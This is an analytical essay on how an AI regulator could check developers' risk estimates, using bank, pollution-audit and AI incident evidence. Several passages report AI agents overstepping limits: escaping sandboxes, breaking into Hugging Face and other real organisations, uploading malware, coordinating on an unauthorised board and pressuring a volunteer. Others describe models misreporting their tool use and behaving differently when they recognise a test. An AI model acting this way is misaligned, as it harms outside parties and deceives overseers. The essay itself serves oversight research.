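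Harmful manipulation is easier to measure in individuals than in society. Researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to talk to an AI model or not, and compare how much their opinions change. They cannot rerun an election without AI, so it is much harder to establish whether AI changed the result.

Loss of control is the hardest case because an AI model with the goal of escaping human control might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding. Years without an incident would then not show how it behaves when it has that chance. Near misses can still count against a developer. If monitors catch an AI model disabling its own logging, a claim that it never resists oversight is false. If they catch nothing, the AI model may have made no attempt or may have hidden its attempts well, and a regulator shouldn't grant relief without other evidence to tell these apart.

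## Whether AI developers' assessments have matched what happened

AI developers have published few risk estimates that anyone can check against what happened. Most comparisons so far cover steps toward harm, such as whether an AI model helps a beginner in a laboratory or how often it does something its user didn't want. Experts expected beginners using AI to have far more success in the laboratory than a trial later found. But developers have also underestimated risk, as when AI models being tested in 2026 broke into real companies' systems.

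### Help for laboratory novices

By 2025, the leading AI models outperformed experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting biological experiments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous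 answers switched off.

In a trial, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Beforehand, a group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The forecast for people with AI was far too high. If each of the 77 had had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer would have succeeded about one time in a million, which is strong evidence that the work was harder than the experts thought. But the forecasters might still have been right about how much AI helps. They expected it to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

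Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Other results also suggest modest help. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

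Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The researchers suggest that experts, who write most biology tests, know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, while novices often can't. A risk model that treats a high score on a written test as a high chance of success in the laboratory will therefore tend to exaggerate the danger from novices.

A reassuring trial doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful. A developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger hasn't predicted that the danger exists. If a regulator counted such precautions as failed forecasts, developers would learn to take fewer of them.

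A developer also could not use this trial to get relief for a new model. A regulator might excuse a model from further biological testing if the model multiplied a novice's chance of success by no more than 1.5. The trial's best estimate, 1.42, is just under that limit, but the top of the range is far above it. The AI models in the trial are also more than a year old. The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

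### OpenAI's forecasts of bad behaviour

OpenAI has produced the closest thing AI has to a bank's backtest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in ChatGPT, such as writing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about the tools it had used. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed each behaviour. They later made the same count in real conversations with GPT-5.4.

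OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. This is good for a new method, but the hospital developer would exceed its limit if criminals got past its safeguards 1.5 times as often as it expected.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which an AI model does arithmetic with its web browser and presents this to the user as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but a developer could make an equally large error about a more harmful one. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

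They also compared their forecasts with the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better overall. It did best on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, coming closer for eight of them. A regulator most needs to know about these changes, but nobody can identify them until the results are in, so the regulator would have to rely on all 20 forecasts beforehand.

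A regulator would want to tighten the test in other ways. The researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, but the forecasts used an improvement to the method that OpenAI made after GPT-5.4 came out. The same AI grader labelled the simulated and real replies, so if it overlooks a certain kind of lie, both counts will be too low and the forecast will look accurate. The study also left out business customers and coding agents. Coding agents can do more damage than a chatbot because they act directly on computer systems.

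OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.5 but never properly scored those forecasts. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report for the next release, OpenAI says it had changed its method too much for a fair comparison to be feasible. It promises to prioritize such checks in future. Under the bank rules, a missing result counts as a failure. An AI regulator could be more lenient and require a developer to keep running its old method until it has scored the old forecasts.

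### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report, published on 9 July 2026, rated the hacking ability of the three new models as "High" but not "Critical", OpenAI's top level. In tests, the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find weaknesses in software but could not by themselves carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users wanted, though "absolute rates remain low".

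Two days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

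The published ratings mostly didn't cover what happened in the attack, so the attack doesn't prove them wrong. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and the report covered only the three models that OpenAI was releasing. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Both models were running with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. OpenAI's forecasts of bad behaviour by its models covered ChatGPT conversations and its employees' coding work, but not hacking tests.

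I still think the attack should make a regulator trust such ratings less. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents shared their discoveries on a message board they had set up without permission, so together they could do things that a test of a single agent would not have revealed. OpenAI had warned when it announced GPT-5.6 that benchmarks can't cover every use people might find for a model or every tool they might connect it to. That was correct, but the warning included no number a regulator could use to decide how much margin to add.

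Outside testing before the release left the same gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, mainly tested GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, not whether it would stay within its instructions. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours, but did not consider the figure robust. The range was wide partly because METR excluded attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several of the longest tasks. The excluded attempts were also relevant evidence, because a major cause of the July attack was that agents searched online for the answers to their tasks.

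The agents misbehaved mostly on tasks they couldn't solve. The hacking test had 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. An assessment based on tasks that a model can solve would have missed most of this behaviour.

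OpenAI also had near misses to learn from. Its agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June and caused it to fail on 4 July. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. A regulator deciding in early July whether to grant OpenAI relief would have learned more from these events than from a rating of "High".

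### Anthropic's connected test systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during six tests. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and the program ran on 15 real systems. The third case involved an internal research model.

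Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left the connection open. Its mistake was about the test systems rather than the models' abilities, since the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Afterwards, Anthropic wrote that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk".

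In terms of a risk model, the chance of a breach in a test is

chance that the test system is connected × chance that the AI model then attacks a real target

Anthropic had in effect set the first number to zero. Once a modeller does that, the second number no longer affects the result, so nobody has a reason to measure it carefully.

Anthropic's usual safeguards were off, as OpenAI's were. Anthropic believes they would have blocked these attacks, so the breaches are poor evidence about the risk to the public from its released models, but better evidence about the risk of developing and testing AI models. A regulator that looked only at the finished product would miss this second risk.

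Six tests out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Even at that rate, Claude broke into three organisations. The rate would have to be below about 1 in 2.7 million for a 95% chance of completing that many tests without a breach.

The breaches also show how easily a developer can have a clean record just because nobody has noticed its failures. The earliest breach happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until it looked in late July. By the time of its report, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. In June, Anthropic could have told a regulator in good faith that its tests had never harmed anyone.

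### Ten of the 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with its own tests that month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven AI models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

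Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. To see how uncertain this is, we can use the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula when there are few events:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. The overall rate comes out between 4.5% and 14.4%, but the models differed a lot:

| AI model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% range |
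|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

These ranges are too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs provide only as much information as about 41 independent ones, the overall range widens to between 3% and 21%.

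The figures describe only this challenge under these conditions, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible for the agent to solve without going beyond its limits. The rate for Mythos 5 is about 5,000 times the rate of breaches in Anthropic's review. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since AISI counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Anthropic's figure also covers many older tests and other models. But a gap that large means a regulator can learn very little from a rate of bad behaviour unless the developer also states the task, the safeguards and the access the model had.

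The institute had judged the danger of open internet access acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as AI improved. A regulator would make the same mistake if it granted relief for one model and let that relief continue for a more capable one.

### Ratings that nobody can score

Many published assessments use words instead of numbers. OpenAI described its rates of unwanted behaviour as "low", and Anthropic has called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models "very low". Nobody can judge whether such a phrase is right without knowing what probability it stands for and over what period.

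Suppose a developer rates 100 dangers as "very low" for the coming year, and three of them happen. The record might be good or terrible:

| What "very low" meant | Expected number | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.015% |

If the phrase meant 10%, the developer was too pessimistic. If it meant 1%, the developer was perhaps unlucky, and if it meant 0.1%, the developer was badly wrong. A developer that chooses the meaning afterwards can always claim to have been right. This need not be dishonest, because its staff may never have agreed on a number.

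A developer could easily fix this by publishing a table that gives a probability range for each phrase, for example that "very low" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The table would prevent the developer from reinterpreting a rating after an accident, and a regulator could compare the rating with the acceptable limit. Even with the table, nobody could confirm a rating for such a rare disaster within a useful time, for the reasons in the last section.

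OpenAI already gives numerical forecasts for some less serious behaviour. It predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT would break its harassment policy. If the real figure is 30, everyone will be able to see that the forecast was too low.

Ratings of ability, such as "High" and "Critical", are a little easier to check because they refer to what an AI model can do. If a developer says that a model can't complete a certain kind of attack and the model then completes one, the developer was wrong. But the absence of such attacks doesn't show that the developer was right, because the model may still be able to carry one out.

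### When an AI model recognises a test

A test result predicts real behaviour only if the AI model behaves the same way in both settings. Models can now often tell tests from real use. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of AI activity came from a test or from real use. According to OpenAI, the model correctly labelled almost 100% of traditional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

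Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it thinks it is in a test. The rate that testers will see is

(1 − chance that it recognises the test) × 2%

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.02% of them. In real use, where it wrongly suspects a test 5.4% of the time, the rate will be about 1.9%. The test therefore underestimates the problem by a factor of about 95, and running it ten times as often would only increase confidence in the wrong figure.

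A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while it is working, and its behaviour may not change if it does. OpenAI's figure for traditional tests also comes from sets of mainly artificial examples, and the company points out that many of its own tests use real conversations. But a developer that relies on clean test results should have to show either that its model can't recognise the tests or that recognising them doesn't change how it behaves.

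Replaying real conversations helps with this. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Coding agents are harder to simulate because they use many tools that respond to their actions. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records of agents at work, one real and one simulated, the model mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it can't replace tests for rare and serious dangers.

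AI models can also mistake the real world for a test. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told that everything around it was a simulation, and believed this for most of each run. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that uploading the malicious program would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it wasn't. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued, while the research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

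Tests can understate or overstate how dangerous a model is. A model that suppresses bad behaviour during tests will look safer than it is. One that attacks freely because it treats the target as fictional may look more dangerous than it would be if it treated the target as real. A regulator can't correct for this with a standard adjustment, because it would first have to know which kind of model it was dealing with.

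### What driverless cars have that AI models lack

Driverless cars are much easier to assess. Companies count the miles their cars drive, which measures exposure, and governments count human drivers' crashes, which provides a benchmark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers.

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars drives 50 million miles and has 60 reported crashes. At the human rate of 190 per 100 million miles, we would expect 95. The ratio is 0.63, and its 95% range, from 0.48 to 0.81, is entirely below one. The comparison could be seriously biased if the cars avoid difficult roads and bad weather, or if companies and human drivers report minor crashes differently. Analysts can address these problems by comparing similar roads and counting only crashes that the police would record in either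 case. The comparison still wouldn't settle whether the cars kill fewer people, since human drivers would cause only about 0.5 deaths in that distance.

Some of the AI evidence comes close to this. The laboratory trial used people who worked without AI as the benchmark, and OpenAI's forecasts measured exposure by the number of replies. The break-ins are harder to interpret. Six of 141,006 tests went wrong, but we don't know how many of the tests really had an open connection, or how often human security testers stray onto the wrong company's systems in similar exercises.

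A regulator could require developers to collect the missing numbers. For AI agents, developers could record the hours of work, the access each agent had, and every attempt to exceed that access, successful or not. The hospital developer could then replace its staff's estimate of 90% with a count of how often its safeguards had stopped real attempts to get help with ransomware, although that count would leave out attempts that nobody noticed.

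## Whether developers shade their estimates, and what independent checks add

A developer that wants relief has a reason to make its risk look small. It can shade an estimate without lying, by picking the most favourable of several reasonable assumptions or by not looking hard for bad news. AI developers have published too few numbers for anyone to measure how often this happens. Economists have measured it in banks, which also calculate their own risk and save money when their estimates are low.

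### Two estimates for the same borrower

In 2007, new capital rules let German banks use their own risk models for loans, and 45 large banks chose to do so. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard method. Each bank estimated every borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, but only the estimates for approved groups affected how much capital it needed.

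Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this to separate the effect of the incentive from differences between borrowers. They compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one whose estimate affected its capital and one whose estimate didn't. Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital, even though both banks were predicting the same event and their estimates should have been about the same.

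The low estimates were also wrong. For loans under the banks' own models, the average estimate was 1.8%, while the share of loans that defaulted was between 2.1% and 3.0% in each year from 2008 to 2012. For the loans still under the standard method, the banks' estimates were about right or slightly too high. The errors were proportionally largest for the borrowers that the banks rated safest:

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using the estimate | Using actual defaults |
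|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans if they had used the actual default rates.

This complicates the case for letting developers earn relief with tested risk models. The German banks had to use each model internally for at least three years before a supervisor would approve it, and then check it every year. The approved models were better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, so a model can evidently rank risks well and still underestimate most of them.

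Some of this has a fairly innocent explanation. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of default, and two honest banks are each equally likely to estimate 1% or 3%. The bank with the lower estimate offers the cheaper loan, so the company borrows from it. The winning estimate will be 1% three times out of four, so it averages 1.5%, a quarter too low, even though neither bank is biased. An AI developer that commissioned two honest risk estimates and submitted the lower one would create the same error.

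Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that it explains everything, because the banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under their own models and 7.9% on the others. If the banks had believed that the first group of borrowers was safer, we would expect them to have charged it less. The rates are estimated from companies' accounts for a smaller set of loans, so I would treat them as good evidence that the banks knew about the extra risk, but not as proof.

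The errors were worst for new loans. Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. The banks do not seem to have cut the estimates on their existing loans, a change that a supervisor would probably have noticed. Loan officers may instead have stopped recording their doubts about a borrower's management or prospects, which would lower the estimates without anyone entering a false number.

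Supervisors had to review hundreds of models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates on the loans, while the researchers could look at all the loans together. Regulators later limited the damage with the output floor, and in 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that included more than 200 on-site examinations.

### When banks are short of capital

If banks shade their risk estimates to save capital, those with little capital should do it most. Plosser and Santos (2014) tested this in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, using large American loans that several banks had made jointly. They had estimates from 15 banks for loans to more than 7,000 borrowers between 2010 and 2013, and compared each bank's estimate with the median for all the reporting banks that shared the loan.

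One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate. Across a whole portfolio, the gap between weak and strong banks could reach one percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement for a typical loan by about a third.

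Plosser and Santos measured how much the banks' estimates disagreed but did not compare them with later defaults, so the weak banks may have been right and the strong ones too pessimistic. A bank with a relaxed attitude to risk might also hold little capital and give low estimates, even if the rules didn't influence it. To address this, they compared each bank with itself over time and found that its estimates still moved with its capital. A constant attitude to risk can't explain that, though a change in attitude could.

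They also considered whether weak banks chose loans they had good reason to feel optimistic about. But the link with capital was even stronger among banks that had organised a new loan, and those banks had other reasons to take part. It was also stronger for private companies, which outsiders know less about. A regulator should expect the same in AI and worry most about the inputs that only the developer can see.

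The two studies differ on where shading is worst. Behn and colleagues find the largest errors among the safest borrowers, which they attribute to the large capital savings from a small cut in a low estimate. Plosser and Santos find more shading of risky loans, which they attribute to banks having to cut a high estimate by more to save the same amount. Part of the difference is due to measurement, since one study mostly compares estimates in proportion and the other in percentage points. But a theory that can explain either result gets little support from this test. The comparisons between estimates of the same borrower are more convincing.

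Trading risk gives a quicker test because estimates can be compared with losses every day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its estimate, at 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But the average was 0.09 before 2007 and rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis.

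When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Greater risk-taking shouldn't have this effect, since a bank that takes more risk should also raise its risk estimate. One innocent explanation is that the crisis reduced some banks' capital and made their models less accurate at the same time.

To test that, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones of the Basel backtest. A bank with a fifth exception has already attracted extra scrutiny and has less to lose from a sixth. Banks just over the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. I think this result supports their argument but doesn't settle the question. The sample is small, most of the exceptions come from one crisis, and a bank that has just had its fifth exception may simply be in a run of large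 losses.

Together, the three studies are strong evidence that banks' risk estimates fall when low estimates are valuable to the banks. They also suggest that an AI regulator should check a developer's estimate most closely when being refused relief would hurt the developer most, such as when a rival has just released a better model.

#### Small choices that add up

Banks have a lot of freedom in how they build their risk models. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova find that the risk a bank reports varies systematically with choices such as the simulation method and the amount of past data it uses. Banks with little capital choose less conservative methods. Each choice may be acceptable on its own, so a supervisor who checks them one by one might approve them all.

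The hospital developer could do the same. Suppose its staff believed that attackers with the AI model's help had a 44% chance of breaking into the network and a 28% chance of reaching the backups, and that its safeguards stopped 88% of attempts. If the developer used 40%, 25% and 90% instead, its estimate of the added damage would fall from about $6.2 million, which is over its limit, to $4 million, which is not. No reviewer could show that any of the three figures it used was unreasonable.

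Comparing a developer's estimates with other people's makes shading harder to hide. A regulator could ask the developer, an outside evaluator and a group of independent experts to fill in the same risk model separately, then check whether the developer's figures were usually the lowest. Plosser and Santos warn that banks that expect such a comparison may report what they think the others will say. The regulator should therefore collect all the estimates before any participant sees the others'.

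### What is known about AI developers

Nobody has done a study like these of AI developers, so the available evidence is about their policies and management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

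Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, meaning checks by staff who didn't do the work. Only Anthropic described a position similar to an executive in charge of risk. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and it was not clear who made the final decision. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors', which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

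These scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would still score only 51%. On governance, however, it would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by adopting practices that others already use.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do in practice. The researchers also had to use judgement in scoring, and their benchmark comes from earlier work at their own organisation, SaferAI. The vague wording is also defensible, because a company that doesn't know what its next model will be able to do may not want to promise a specific response.

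Weak governance leaves fewer people in a position to notice shading and stop it, so a regulator has less reason to rely on the company's word. It doesn't prove that the estimates are biased, since a careful team can produce an honest figure at a company with no risk executive. The German banks' estimates were too low even though the banks had risk management teams, yearly checks and a supervisor.

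The same caution applies to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic did not want to slow down while its rivals carried on. This concern has some merit, since a careful developer that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead.

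The change shows how Anthropic would respond to a high risk but not whether it would report one. It could even make honest reporting easier. Under the old pledge, a high estimate might have forced the company to stop, and the bank studies suggest that estimates become less reliable when so much depends on them. Under the new policy, a high estimate has milder consequences for the company but also does less to protect people. A regulator that grants valuable relief for a low estimate restores the incentive to underestimate risk, so it needs other people to check the figure.

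### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has let an outside organisation examine several of its risk assessments. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible", and agreed with that assessment. Sabotage here means actions an AI model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

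METR saw much more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the full, unredacted report and a draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams. METR could also send the company written questions and interview key employees. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

The Anthropic team behind the first report largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the team says that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but it preferred to publish without waiting and listed some possible improvements in an appendix. The outside review therefore added criticisms to the public record without changing the main conclusion.

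METR also judged whether Anthropic was justified in redacting parts of the public Opus 4.6 report. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the missing text was important, whether the stated reasons were good, and whether the company had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's (METR, 2026). This review is useful because readers of the public version can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or conceals a weak argument.

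The reviews affected the text of later reports too. METR (2026) received a version of the Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and reviewed both. It also reviewed the original and revised versions of a section on the danger that AI could automate research and development, where Anthropic again argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR recommends that readers use its original review of that section, because that review covers what Anthropic first submitted.

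A regulator should insist on keeping the first version of a developer's report as well as the corrected one. Suppose the hospital developer first claims that its safeguards stop 97% of attempts, then changes this to 90% after a reviewer objects. The corrected figure is better for deciding about this AI model, but the original is better evidence of how far to trust the developer next time. If the regulator only ever sees corrected reports, it can't tell which developers were careful in the first place.

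In these reviews, METR mostly tested Anthropic's argument rather than building its own case, and it depended heavily on what the company chose to share. Such a reviewer can find a gap in the reasoning or an overconfident claim, but it may have no way to discover an unfavourable test that nobody mentions.

METR carried out an outside evaluation with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more control over what it wrote, than developers had allowed in earlier outside evaluations. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and wants regular outside assessments to become normal throughout the industry.

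But the companies took part voluntarily, and optional outside review can easily lapse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) notes that the trust helping to oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models also leaves a gap in outside review.

### From reviews to audits

The word "audit" can describe anything from an afternoon spent reading a company's documents to months of testing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, proposes a scale of assurance levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

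For the hospital developer, a basic audit might confirm that the 90% figure matches the test results in its files. A more thorough auditor would repeat some of the tests. At the highest level, the auditor would need to take the logs directly from the developer's systems and check that nobody had deleted failed runs or tested a safer version of the AI model than the one on sale. A regulator that grants relief should say which level it requires, since a developer that hides results can still pass a basic audit.

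Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, will be a big improvement on waiting for a whistleblower. But a developer may release and replace an AI model between two audits, so a yearly audit is better suited to checking how a company makes its estimates than to confirming the estimate for a particular model. California will designate auditors under SB 813 but leaves audits voluntary.

Some companies have promised more frequent contact. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could see problems as they develop. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, an outsider who could read the logs and talk to several OpenAI teams might have connected the warning signs that the company missed.

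Working inside a company also makes it harder to stay independent. Evaluators may come to like their colleagues, hope for a job there or avoid a complaint that could end their access. Nuclear inspectors face some of the same pressures, but they work for the regulator, and a plant's owner can't make them leave. The AI companies' promises are voluntary. At a minimum, embedded evaluators should be able to report to the regulator without asking the company first, and the regulator should be told if the company restricts what the evaluators can see.

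### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on the developer for business also has a reason to shade its findings. The best test of this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. In a two-year study there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for some of the plants.

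In the new system, auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The rest of the plants kept the usual system, so the researchers could compare the two.

Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report without meeting the standard.

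The experiment is strong evidence that the auditor's incentives matter, because when the researchers changed those incentives, both the reports and the pollution changed. It doesn't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts together.

Some arithmetic shows why a regulator would want more than one of them. Suppose an auditor charges the hospital developer $500,000 a year, and a bad report gives the developer a 50% chance of hiring someone else next year. Honesty then costs the auditor $250,000 on average. If the regulator re-checks one audit in five and catches 80% of false reports, a false report has a 16% chance of discovery. The penalty would have to be more than

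$250,000 ÷ 0.16 ≈ $1.56 million

to make honesty worthwhile for an auditor that cared only about money. If the regulator assigns the auditor and the developer can't replace it, the cost of honesty disappears and a much smaller penalty is enough. Re-checks are still necessary, because an auditor with no fear of losing its client might also do very little work.

SB 813's ban on payments that depend on the result removes only part of the pressure on auditors, since a developer that can choose its auditor can still hire a different one. An unpaid reviewer can also face this pressure if it needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model.

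The Gujarat system would need changes for AI. There are only a few leading developers and not many people qualified to audit them, so a random choice might pick someone who used to work for the developer or owns shares in it. The regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove those with a conflict of interest and choose at random from the rest. Because there would be so few audits, it could also re-check part of every one.

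A harder problem is that auditors can't check every input to a risk model by measuring it again. Inspectors can re-measure a chimney's emissions the next week. Auditors could similarly check the hospital developer's safeguards by repeating a sample of the attempts to get forbidden help, if they did so before the developer changed the system. They couldn't do this for the number of criminal groups that will attack hospitals next year. When two honest auditors could reach very different figures for an input, even a well-paid and randomly chosen auditor can't say much more than whether the developer's figure is within a reasonable range.

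Regulators could also check whether too many estimates fall just inside the limit, as the Gujarat auditors' results did. This pattern wouldn't prove that developers had shaded their estimates, because a developer that honestly kept adding safeguards until it met the limit would also end up just inside it. The hospital developer's $4 million estimate, with a limit of $5 million, could have come about either way. In Gujarat, the researchers could tell the difference because they had true emissions to compare with the reports. An AI regulator would have to test the safeguards itself to make a similar comparison.

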